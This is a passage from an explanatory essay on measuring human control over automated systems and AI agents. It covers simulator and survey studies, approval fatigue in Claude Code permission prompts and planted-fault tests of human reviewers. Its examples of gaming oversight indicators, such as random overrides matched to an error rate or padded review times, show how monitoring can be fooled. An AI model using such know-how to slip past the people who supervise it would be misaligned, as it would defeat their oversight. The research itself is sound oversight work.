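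A rating of control should not mainly measure something else, such as how pleasant the experience was. The survey of experienced control in the 2025 experiment included statements about time pressure and about feeling uncomfortable with decisions, so someone under little pressure could get a good score partly because she was relaxed. To check for this, researchers could have people drive the same simulated car with the same automation twice, once with a comfortable seat and a quiet cabin and once with a hard seat and a loud engine. If people rated their control higher when they were more comfortable, the ratings would partly measure comfort.

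A measure of control should give different results for arrangements that clearly allow different amounts of it. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can serve as such a test. Twenty-one people without medical training played doctors in a simulated pandemic, deciding who would get one of three intensive care beds or six ordinary hospital beds. Each person did this under four arrangements: alone, with advice from a computer agent, with some patients assigned to the agent, and with the agent deciding about every patient from instructions given beforehand.

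Participants' ratings of control did not differ detectably between the four arrangements, even though in the last one they could not influence decisions once the agent had started. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Van den Bosch and colleagues also doubt one of the statements they used to measure control, which was about whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care. A participant could be satisfied with the distribution while having had no control over it.

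Their behavioural proxy was the share of decisions that followed ethical guidelines, as judged by a medical expert. Average compliance was highest when people and the agent divided the patients, lower when the agent decided everything, and lowest when participants worked alone, even though nobody else could then influence their decisions. Lack of practice may partly explain the last result, because everyone worked alone in the first round. Still, the order doesn't match the amount of control people had. Compliance seems to reflect how good the decisions were at least as much as who controlled them, and the researchers note that a team can comply by coincidence.

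They also compared decisions with the personal values participants had stated earlier, such as whether age should matter. This measure was close to zero in all four arrangements. The researchers suspect that they asked about values in an unsuitable way, perhaps because abstract statements did not evoke the emotions of a real decision.

An operator's hit rate in a simulator is useful if it predicts how well she will supervise the robot at real fires. Suppose a fire brigade tests 40 operators and follows them for a year. If the 20 with the highest hit rates catch 80 of the 100 mistakes the robot makes on their shifts, and the other 20 catch only 50 out of 100, the hit rate has predicted how well they supervise. If each group catches 65, the hit rate measures little more than skill at the simulator.

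Deaths and injuries would be poor outcomes for checking a measure of control, because they are rare and depend heavily on luck. The number of mistakes caught is better, but the brigade must also know how many mistakes there were, which is easiest if it plants some itself.

### When two proxies agree for the wrong reason

Some of these tests provide less protection than others. If researchers check telemetry and ratings only against each other and the two agree, they may conclude that both measure control, when both could be measuring something else. A comfortable driver may steer gently and report feeling in control even in a car whose behaviour she can hardly influence. In the earlier calculation, agreement raised the chance of picking the better alarm from 70% to 84%. But if telemetry and ratings both follow only comfort, they will always agree, and the chance will still be 70%.

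The firefighting experiment shows how easily this could happen. To score interventions, Verhagen and colleagues needed a standard for which decisions the robot should hand over, and they acknowledge that no absolute ground truth exists for this. They asked 54 people how comfortable they would be if the robot made various decisions. Comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2, so they used that value as the standard. The survey of experienced control also covers discomfort. If the scores for interventions and experienced control had agreed closely, comfort could have been part of the reason, even though one score came from a computer log and the other from a questionnaire. Verhagen and colleagues think a different standard would probably not have changed their results much, but that would not make the two scores independent.

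Adding more proxies does not solve the problem. Heart rate and pupil size may also change when a driver relaxes, so many of the 34 indicators could agree even if they measure comfort rather than control. Testing for independence helps more because it can rule out comfort as the explanation, but it works only for alternatives that someone has thought of. After excluding comfort, researchers might discover that both proxies vary with the driver's confidence or experience with video games.

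Comparing groups known to differ and predicting later outcomes can avoid the circularity of checking the proxies only against each other, because both tests use a fact that comes from neither proxy. A driving simulator like the one George and colleagues used allows a crude comparison of groups. Researchers could disconnect the steering wheel during half of the drives while keeping the ride equally smooth. Drivers who tried to steer would have less control in those drives, whatever they felt. If a proposed measure of control was not lower in those drives, it would have failed the test.

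Passing this test would show only that the measure can distinguish some control from almost none. It may still miss smaller differences, such as those between two competent operators. Checking for those requires the test of prediction, with a later outcome that is not just another rating. The number of mistakes an operator catches would be a suitable outcome for testing a measure of her ability to notice and correct them, but it would not show whether she accepts responsibility for the robot. Testing an interview about responsibility requires a different outcome, such as whether the people who said they would answer for the robot did so when something went wrong.

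## Whether feeling in control shows being in control

Tracing, one part of meaningful human control, requires a person who is aware of their responsibility, and a measure that left out people's own reports would have very little evidence of that awareness. For example, the attendant on the town shuttle accepts that he will answer for an accident, but someone has to ask him to find this out. Cameras and logs would record him sitting in the same seat and watching the same road even if he thought somebody else would take the blame.

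An interviewer could also ask the attendant whether he could stop the shuttle if it failed to detect a cyclist. Nobody is better placed than the attendant to report who he thinks would have to answer for an accident, because that is a question about his own state of mind. But whether he could stop in time depends on the brakes, the view from his seat and his own reactions, and he may be wrong about these, as he may be about the shuttle's weight.

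Questions about understanding are more like the question about stopping. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers rated how far they agreed that they sufficiently understood the car's behaviour. A driver can sincerely agree without knowing that the car sometimes fails to detect motorcyclists. Tracing requires someone who actually understands the system, so a quiz about the car is better evidence than a rating.

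Even a rating of responsibility can be hard to interpret. A driver who rates his responsibility at 9 out of 10 may mean that he was steering, that the law would hold him liable, or that he would feel guilty about a crash. George and colleagues recognised this ambiguity, but they worried that separate questions would confuse or bias the drivers. They used one statement about feeling responsible for the driving task, then asked open questions at the end to find out what people had meant.

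### Computed, measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer tested whether people know how much they contribute to decisions they make with a machine's help. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory where four items in ten were defective. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and the defective ones were taller on average. A light showed the output of an automatic classifier, red for defective and green for sound. The student then accepted or rejected the item.

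The task was harder when the heights of sound and defective items overlapped more. An ideal inspector working alone would be right about 69% of the time in the hard version and about 87% in the easy one. Each student did one version with two classifiers in turn, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two classifiers that were equally good at telling the items apart. One used the threshold that suited the students' task. The other used a threshold that favored catching defects so strongly that only about half of its red lights were correct.

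Douer and Meyer compared three quantities. The computed share is what the ResQu model predicts for a perfectly rational inspector. The measured share comes from applying the same formula to the students' actual decisions. The felt share is the average of 1-to-7 ratings on three statements about how much the student had relied on the classifier, scored so that a higher number means a larger human contribution.

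| Task and classifier | Computed share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor classifier | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, good classifier | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, poor classifier | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good classifier | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: hard task, good classifier, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: hard task, good classifier, unsuitable threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

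The three columns rise and fall together across the six rows, with a correlation of 0.98 between the computed and measured shares and 0.94 between the measured and felt shares. The biggest disagreement is between what students did and what they should have done. With the hard task and a good classifier, a rational inspector would have contributed 12%, but students contributed 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the classifier's. In the first experiment, the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

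It is harder to say whether the students overestimated or underestimated their actual contribution. Nobody asked them to think in units of entropy, so nothing justifies converting their ratings to percentages. If a rating of 1 meant 0% and a rating of 7 meant 100%, the students in every row would have underestimated their part. The 2.5 in the second row, for example, would mean 25%, far below the measured 46%. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of averages before comparing them, so their statement that the students judged their contribution "quite accurately" applies only to the pattern. The ratings show that the students felt they contributed less with a better classifier, which was true.

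Averages also hide differences between people. One student may rate a contribution 5 when another would rate it 3, but across 30 students such differences partly cancel out. The investigator of the motorcycle crash has only one driver, so she cannot average them out.

The students' ratings seem to have depended less on what they had done than on how good they thought the classifier was. In both experiments, the statistical link through their opinion of the classifier was stronger than the link through their measured contribution. If the link through opinion is causal, an advertisement that exaggerates a car's abilities could make drivers feel that they contribute less, even if they steer as before. The experiments can't establish that it is causal, because the researchers did not vary a classifier's reputation separately from its quality.

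Every student also had the final say on every item, so their authority stayed the same when the classifier improved, even though their ratings fell. The ratings are therefore misleading if control consists of authority, but encouraging if it consists of contribution.

The same statements could help distinguish Ines from Tom when the loan program is always right, which the ResQu formula cannot do. Ines could honestly say that she would have done about as well without the program, and Tom could not, so if both answer honestly, three simple questions distinguish them better than a year of their decisions does.

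### The sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. They can measure it by asking people about it or by using a phenomenon called *intentional binding*. If a tone sounds one second after a key press, people tend to perceive the interval as shorter when they pressed the key deliberately than when a machine pushed their finger onto it. Researchers treat this shortening as an indirect sign that someone experienced the effect as their own doing. A person who wants to seem in control can easily choose the top rating on a questionnaire, but probably won't know to underestimate the delay too.

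Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both methods in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Avoiding another aircraft meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also set the heading, and at the highest it also carried out the change while the participant watched.

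A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked then appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. After nine manoeuvres at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of causation, although automation had no detectable effect on estimates of the shortest delay. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average). At the highest level, participants had no button press to time from, so they used a light and a sound instead, which may have affected their estimates. The lower three levels make a fairer comparison because participants always pressed the button, and at those levels they still felt less agency when the computer had chosen the heading.

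In this experiment, then, participants felt more in control when they had more control. That feeling also reflected a difference that a count of approvals would miss, since participants approved every manoeuvre at all three of those levels. But the levels were few and easy to tell apart, and each participant did all the manoeuvres at one level before moving to another. Berberian and colleagues note that people's judgements of agency often do not match their actual control when it is unclear who did what. A driver whose hands rest on a wheel that is turning by itself may well be in that position. Berberian and colleagues also left for later research the question of whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance.

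*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* concludes from this experiment that automation changes how people perceive the causes of events, as well as how much they credit to themselves. If so, a driver's account of what caused a crash may depend partly on how automated the car was, and investigators should be careful about using that account to judge how much the automation contributed.

A weak sense of agency does not prove that a person lacked control, either. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which people felt less agency when they acted under orders than when they chose freely. People who gave orders also felt less agency than when they acted by themselves. A commander who orders a strike and an operator who carries it out might therefore both report little agency, even though the strike would not have happened without the commander's decision. A researcher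 who relied on their ratings alone might conclude that nobody had been in control.

Such ratings could still be a useful warning. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed that operators cope badly when they have to take over from failed automation partly because they have lost their sense of agency. If so, the feeling helps people intervene, and designers have reason to protect it even though it is an unreliable measure of control.

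### Asking people who were not there

Since people may misjudge their own control, an alternative is to ask outsiders. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, did this in an online experiment. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it could not handle and signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

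Each participant read one of five versions of the story, in which Robyn was either watching the road, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take over, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the crash.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware and less able to take over, but they blamed the driver, Robyn, somewhat more when she was distracted than when she was attentive. The 99% confidence interval for this increase only just excluded zero. In the researchers' statistical model, participants assigned about 56 points less responsibility to the manufacturer than to Robyn, and about 65 points less to the car. They did not assign a larger share to either when Robyn was less able to intervene.

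Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they accept the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Some participants may have been using a different rule, the one people apply to drunk drivers. Someone who chooses to read the news in a car that may need her help can be to blame for being unable to give it. That rule would justify blaming the newsreader more than the daydreamer, since people do not usually decide to daydream, but participants blamed the two about equally. Many participants also argued that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising by using the car. Of the 250 recruits, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car, so most had little experience from which to judge how hard that job is.

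The study shows that people can recognise that a driver had less ability and still blame her no less. An investigator therefore cannot infer how much control a driver had from how much the public blames her. The study doesn't show how often a real driver in Robyn's position would have avoided the crash, because the ratings of ability were also only opinions.

The employees of the cheese factory judged their control-room operator in a similar way. Douer and colleagues gave the same five employees two more stories besides the one in which he obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. In one, he obeyed a false alert when only 400 litres were left and the alert seemed more plausible. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him only partly responsible this time, although obeying was the best policy in both that story and the original. In the other, he suspected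 a false alert, climbed the ladder to check and found the container empty. Three of the five held him responsible for the 15-minute delay.

The operator can therefore expect blame for obeying a false alert and for checking a true one. Douer and Meyer mention the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Such a person bears the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, even if they had little power to prevent the failure.

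### What Tesla drivers could report

Laboratory tasks last an hour or two, but owners of automated cars may supervise them for years. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, both of which require the driver to supervise. The interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered situations in which drivers had felt unsafe, how their trust had changed and how they normally used the systems.

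Drivers can judge some aspects of tracking well because they know what they wanted the car to do. If a driver says she wanted the car to slow down in heavy rain and it did not, her report reveals a possible tracking failure that a speed record alone would not. Suryana and colleagues found that tracking failed because of technical limitations, bad weather and poor infrastructure, and that users' satisfaction did not always match the system's technical performance. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), an earlier analysis of interviews with Full Self-Driving users, found that drivers generally felt safe and trusted the car when it tracked their reasons, but with notable exceptions. A driver's feeling of safety therefore cannot replace a check of what the car did.

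The interviews are also useful evidence about tracing, which Suryana and colleagues found depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were and which system they were using. Earlier research they cite found that some Autopilot users had begun to watch the road like passengers, and that a few had slept at the wheel. If a driver says he is responsible for the car but mentions, while describing an ordinary trip, that he sometimes naps at the wheel, the description is probably more informative than the claim of responsibility.

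A driver who only said "I am responsible" would be less informative, because they could be repeating Tesla's instructions without having thought about what it would mean to be held responsible for a death. The instructions for the test version warned that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and made every driver responsible for staying alert.

The interviews could not show how quickly any of these drivers would have taken over in an emergency, or how common a belief or habit is among Tesla drivers in general. The researchers recruited people through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and through referrals, and Tesla had chosen the users of the test version partly by their safety scores. The interviewers also had not introduced the concept of meaningful human control, and a driver who never mentioned responsibility may not have been asked about it. Suryana and colleagues applied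 the concept afterwards to answers about other things, and George and colleagues object that the questions were not designed to measure it.

### Testing the two uses of ratings

Ratings can serve as evidence of awareness or as evidence of ability, and they need different tests for each.

When a rating is evidence that someone is aware of their responsibility, the main danger is that the answer is insincere or vague. A bank could test for insincerity by asking 200 loan reviewers whether they would be held personally accountable for a bad decision, with 100 chosen at random to answer under their own names and the other 100 answering anonymously. If 90 of the named reviewers and 87 of the anonymous ones said yes, the bank would have little reason to think the named reviewers were trying to please their managers. If only 45 of the anonymous reviewers said yes, many of the named answers would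 be worthless as evidence.

If people answer sincerely, their behavior should also reflect their answers. Suppose the bank triples the number of files each reviewer must approve in a day. Reviewers who believe they will be held responsible for every decision have more reason to object than those who think the program's supplier will be. If both groups object equally often, the question may have measured only whether people remember their job description. This test is weaker than the anonymous survey because reviewers may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

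Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. Suryana proposes that people keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continually perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a driver may give a lower rating after a quiet trip than after a frightening one, despite having the same duty on both. The lower rating would be accurate evidence that the driver's awareness had faded, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

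Ratings of ability are harder to validate because they can be sincere and precise but still wrong. A programmer may be confident that she thoroughly checked an AI agent's code even though she missed a serious bug. George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's failures tended to give higher ratings for sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

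Researchers could test whether such ratings reflect ability by asking drivers, before the automation fails, how well they could intervene, so that a lucky escape cannot influence the answer. Suppose 100 drivers give ratings, and the automation then fails in the same way for each of them, without any warning. If 40 of the 50 most confident drivers avoid the crash and only 20 of the other 50 do, the ratings are useful evidence of ability. If 30 in each group avoid it, the ratings are useless as evidence of ability. If the confident drivers crash more often, a car maker who relied on the ratings would choose the wrong design.

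A further experiment could change how much control drivers seem to have without changing their actual control. Researchers would give half of the drivers a large red button marked "take over", connected to nothing, and make sure that nobody needed to press it before giving a rating. Both groups would have the same steering wheel and the same automation. If the drivers with the button rated their ability to intervene two points higher on average, the button would have raised their ratings without giving them any more control.

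## Whether recorded behaviour shows control, and how planted faults can check it

Telemetry is attractive because it records what people do rather than how much control they feel. A button connected to nothing may make a driver feel more in control, but it won't shorten the time she takes to stop the car. The four views disagree about how much telemetry can show. The ResQu model uses only a record of what happened. People who doubt that control has a true value can accept records as evidence of some aspects of tracking, but not of tracing. Those who grade conditions need records to check whether a well-trained reviewer like Tom reviews anything in practice.

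The disagreement matters most for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing and running software. People usually supervise an agent through a screen, so a computer can log nearly everything the supervisor does.

### What a log can contain

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording work that people and agents share. It has separate entries for events such as approving, rejecting or overriding an agent's output, passing a decision to someone else, and pausing the agent. An override entry can include the exact change and the person's reason. The format also records when a reviewer declines to decide, so that this can be distinguished from a reviewer being away.

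An organisation can calculate several measures from a log like this:

- the *override rate*, the share of the system's decisions or recommendations that a person changes or rejects
- the *edit rate*, the share that a person alters before approving
- the *approval time*, from seeing a proposal to approving it
- the *interruption rate*, how often a person stops the agent while it is working
- the *time to halt*, from the decision to stop the agent until it has stopped

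Some of these measures can be strong evidence that supervision is missing. If Tom approves a 3,000-word loan file after 30 seconds, he hasn't read it, because at 250 words a minute he could have read only 125 words. But a long approval time is weak evidence that he has read it, since he could have left the file open while he made coffee. Time to halt, measured in a drill where a manager calls out "stop", shows the bank whether the stop button works and how fast the reviewer reaches it, but not whether she would have noticed a problem herself.

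Shahid and colleagues point out that existing audit logs may show that something happened but not why a person approved, rejected or changed it. Recording reasons for overrides helps with this. Their format also allows signed approvals, which would prove that Tom approved a file but not that he opened it first.

### What developers have published

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company thinks many users are clicking by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". When the agent instead presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them.

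Perfectly attentive users would produce the same two figures if 97% of the commands were harmless and 39% of the plans were not what the user wanted, so the figures don't establish that people pay attention to plans but not to prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate also excludes every command that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The approval rate therefore depends on which prompts people have switched off. If someone who approves 97 of every 100 prompts switched off 94 of the ones she approves, she would approve three of the remaining six. Her approval rate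 would fall to 50% without her reading any more carefully.

An earlier Anthropic study looked at how people's oversight of an agent changes as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users stop approving each step and interrupt when something seems unusual.

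That would be a sensible way to supervise, and the figures fit it, but they also fit a less reassuring explanation. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it starts, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If she stops approving steps, she will encounter the same errors only after a step has started and will interrupt more often, even if she watches no more closely.

Automated reviewers can also have high approval rates. OpenAI reports that, in a sample of internal use, the automated reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it. The company treats that figure as a measure of usability, or how rarely the reviewer gets in the way. To measure safety, it tests the reviewer on dangerous cases and counts how many it denies. Some of these cases are invented because ordinary use produces too few. The same approach works for human reviewers.

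### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the bank's loan program makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the bank has started to watch its reviewers' override rates. Ines reads every file, finds all 20 errors and overrides them. Tom has heard that anyone with no overrides will have to explain himself, so he picks 20 files at random and overturns the program's decision on each. Since 20 files in 1,000 contain an error, the number of errors he can expect to catch is

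$$20 \times \frac{20}{1000} = 0.4$$

Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%, but about two times in three one of them will catch no bad decisions, and he turns 19 or 20 sound decisions into bad ones.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses how people should oversee AI models that write, defend and test software. One check it proposes compares a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This check would have exposed Tom when he signed everything, if the bank had looked at enough files. If a program makes one error in 1,000 decisions, even a perfect reviewer has about a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in 500 files. The check can't expose Tom now, because his override rate exactly matches the program's error rate.

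A much higher override rate would not prove he was supervising, either. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends examining individual cases as well.

Tom's random overrides are an example of a wider problem with using a measure as a target. If the bank requires five minutes per file, he can open a file and look at his phone. If it requires a written reason for each override, he can paste "income not verified" every time. Even a diligent reviewer with 900 files a day could meet the five-minute requirement only by keeping several files open at once, because spending five minutes on each would take 75 hours.

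### Planting faults

The bank can get a much better measure by adding files for which it already knows the right answer. It plants errors in 50 files, for instance by having the program use an income twice what the applicant's payslips show, and makes sure that nobody lends or refuses money based on these files. Ines might catch 45 of the errors. Tom, who still overturns one file in 50 at random, catches about one, and his chance of catching five or more is below 1%.

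Tom can't raise this score by waiting. He could raise it by overturning far more files, but then he would also overturn many sound decisions, which the bank can count. His best remaining option is to look for errors, which is what the bank wanted him to do.

Planted faults also help when the program has made no errors of its own, where the ResQu formula does not distinguish Ines from Tom. The planted files show what each of them does when the program goes wrong, which is the kind of evidence the tracking condition requires. The drives in George and colleagues' simulator in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist serve the same purpose, and nobody could safely stage them on a public road.

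Fifty faults give only a rough estimate. If Ines catches 45, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The test easily distinguishes her from Tom, but not from a colleague who catches 42.

As with the operator of the firefighting robot, the number of catches is not enough by itself, because some interventions may be unnecessary. *Signal detection theory*, developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, deals with this by sorting decisions into four outcomes:

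| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Program is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Program is right | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate is again the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions she overrides. The bank can measure the false-alarm rate only if it has some files it knows are sound, so Ghanem's proposed test set includes flawless cases to match the flawed ones.

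The two rates together give an estimate of how well a reviewer can tell errors from sound decisions. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, her sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 2% becomes about −2.05. This is the same kind of sensitivity that Douer and Meyer gave the operator of their imaginary weapon, except that the bank estimates it from her decisions. The formula assumes that the evidence of error follows a bell curve across files, and that the curve is equally wide for bad and sound decisions.

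Suppose the next batch of files is harder, so Ines now makes some mistakes. Suppose also that a third reviewer, Carla, distrusts the program and overturns half of its sound decisions.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 2% | 3.3 |
| Tom | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Carla | 98% | 50% | 2.1 |

A bank that counted only catches would rank Carla above Ines. The sensitivities show that Ines is better at recognising errors, while Carla is more willing to override. Carla's caution may still be useful if a bad loan costs far more than a second look at a good one.

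Anthropic ran a planted-fault test with 1,053 professional testers, hired for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

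If these testers rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject prompts (3% of the time), their sensitivity was about 0.8, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but not well. This is a rough guess, since ordinary users may reject prompts for reasons unrelated to danger.

The experiment is much more informative than the 97% approval rate, because attentive users could have produced that rate but would not have approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The drop in long sessions could partly reflect who gets that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

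Anthropic published these results to support a product decision to have an automated check, rather than the user, review commands. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. As with Carla, interpreting that figure requires a false-alarm rate.

### Thirty-six programmers and a hidden defect

A permission prompt records little more than a click. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected much more data on people checking an AI agent's work. Their 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and could program in Python. Six were beginners, 23 were intermediate and seven were advanced. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals. The researchers also logged keystrokes, cursor movements, messages to the agent and every run of the code.

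In two of the tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others the code had a blatant defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two the code passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, and the researchers had told them that it covered only basic functions. Each participant did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did another three.

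In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but a silent defect made it ignore the refunds. For a member who paid €30 and got €30 back, the code would have given a total of €30 instead of zero. A participant could find this by reading the code or by testing a charge with an equal refund. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

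Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how people rate their own checking. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

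The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. They traced how far participants got in each one:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). A manager who only counted extra checks would have found supervision in 92% of these tasks. Many of the checks were too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant had produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

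The number of extra checks also did not reflect participants' improvement. They made at least one extra check in 92% of the silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, and they understood the results better. Seeing their first results and having more practice may both have helped.

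Confidence was no better as a guide. Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. But participants who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably spend more time or run more tests than others. If the same holds for loan reviewers, the bank would learn more from a fall in Ines's rating than from the difference between her rating and Tom's.

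Time was the most promising of the automatic records. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. They were also not typing for about 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with about 43% on the others. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Keyboard logs are hard to interpret because a reviewer who has stopped typing to think looks the same in them as one who has left the room.

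Gaze did not reliably distinguish success from failure, though an eye tracker can show whether someone is looking at the screen. Across all participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) than failed ones, at 147 a minute compared with 167. But the overall figures partly compared different people. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the successful task had about seven more fixations a minute. The watch's measurements did not distinguish success from failure either, although averages over a whole task could hide brief changes.

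So the three kinds of oversight often did not occur together, and only the planted defect revealed this. Without it, the researchers would have had 71 finished programs, most of them checked at least once and handed in with confidence. However, the study's measure of effective oversight counts only hits, so it would not penalise someone who also "corrected" code that was fine.

### Indicators for software and for finance

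Two proposals from 2026, Ghanem's and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), would build planted faults into everyday supervision. The second is a working draft that proposes a standard document stating what an agent may do and what evidence there is that it stays within those limits.

Hsu and colleagues sort agents into tiers by how independently they work. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In tier T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. One of their examples of T2 is a loan agent that checks an applicant's credit and income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the bank's records. If the log shows that the person approves these changes by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if it is configured to require approval for each one.

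| | Ghanem (software) | Hsu and colleagues (finance) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Share caught over time, and share caught without the machine's help | Share of incorrect actions caught, with the system intercepting the rest |
| Overrides | Override rate compared with the machine's error rate | Rejection rate and edit rate |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available | Full distribution of approval times |
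| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Whether the reviewer sees which specific resource the action affects |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the machine's | Not among these indicators |
| Stopping the system | Time to halt in drills | Not among these indicators |

The distribution of approval times is more useful than the median. If Tom leaves 501 files open for six minutes each and approves the other 499 after five seconds, his median is six minutes, the same as for a reviewer who spends six minutes on every file. The distribution would show both groups of files.

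Ghanem's most valuable addition is the judgement recorded in advance. If Ines writes "refuse" before she sees that the program also recommends refusing, her agreement is evidence that she assessed the application. Tom could write an answer at random, but if the program approves half of all applications, he would disagree with it about half the time and have many disagreements to explain. The drawback is that the reviewer has to work out an answer to every application herself, which removes much of the point of having the program.

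Neither proposal sets a minimum catch rate for these indicators, so an organisation would have to set its own. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and Hsu and colleagues circulated their draft for comment. Their agreement on planted faults is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well reviewers would catch them or how long any benefit would last.

### What planted faults leave open

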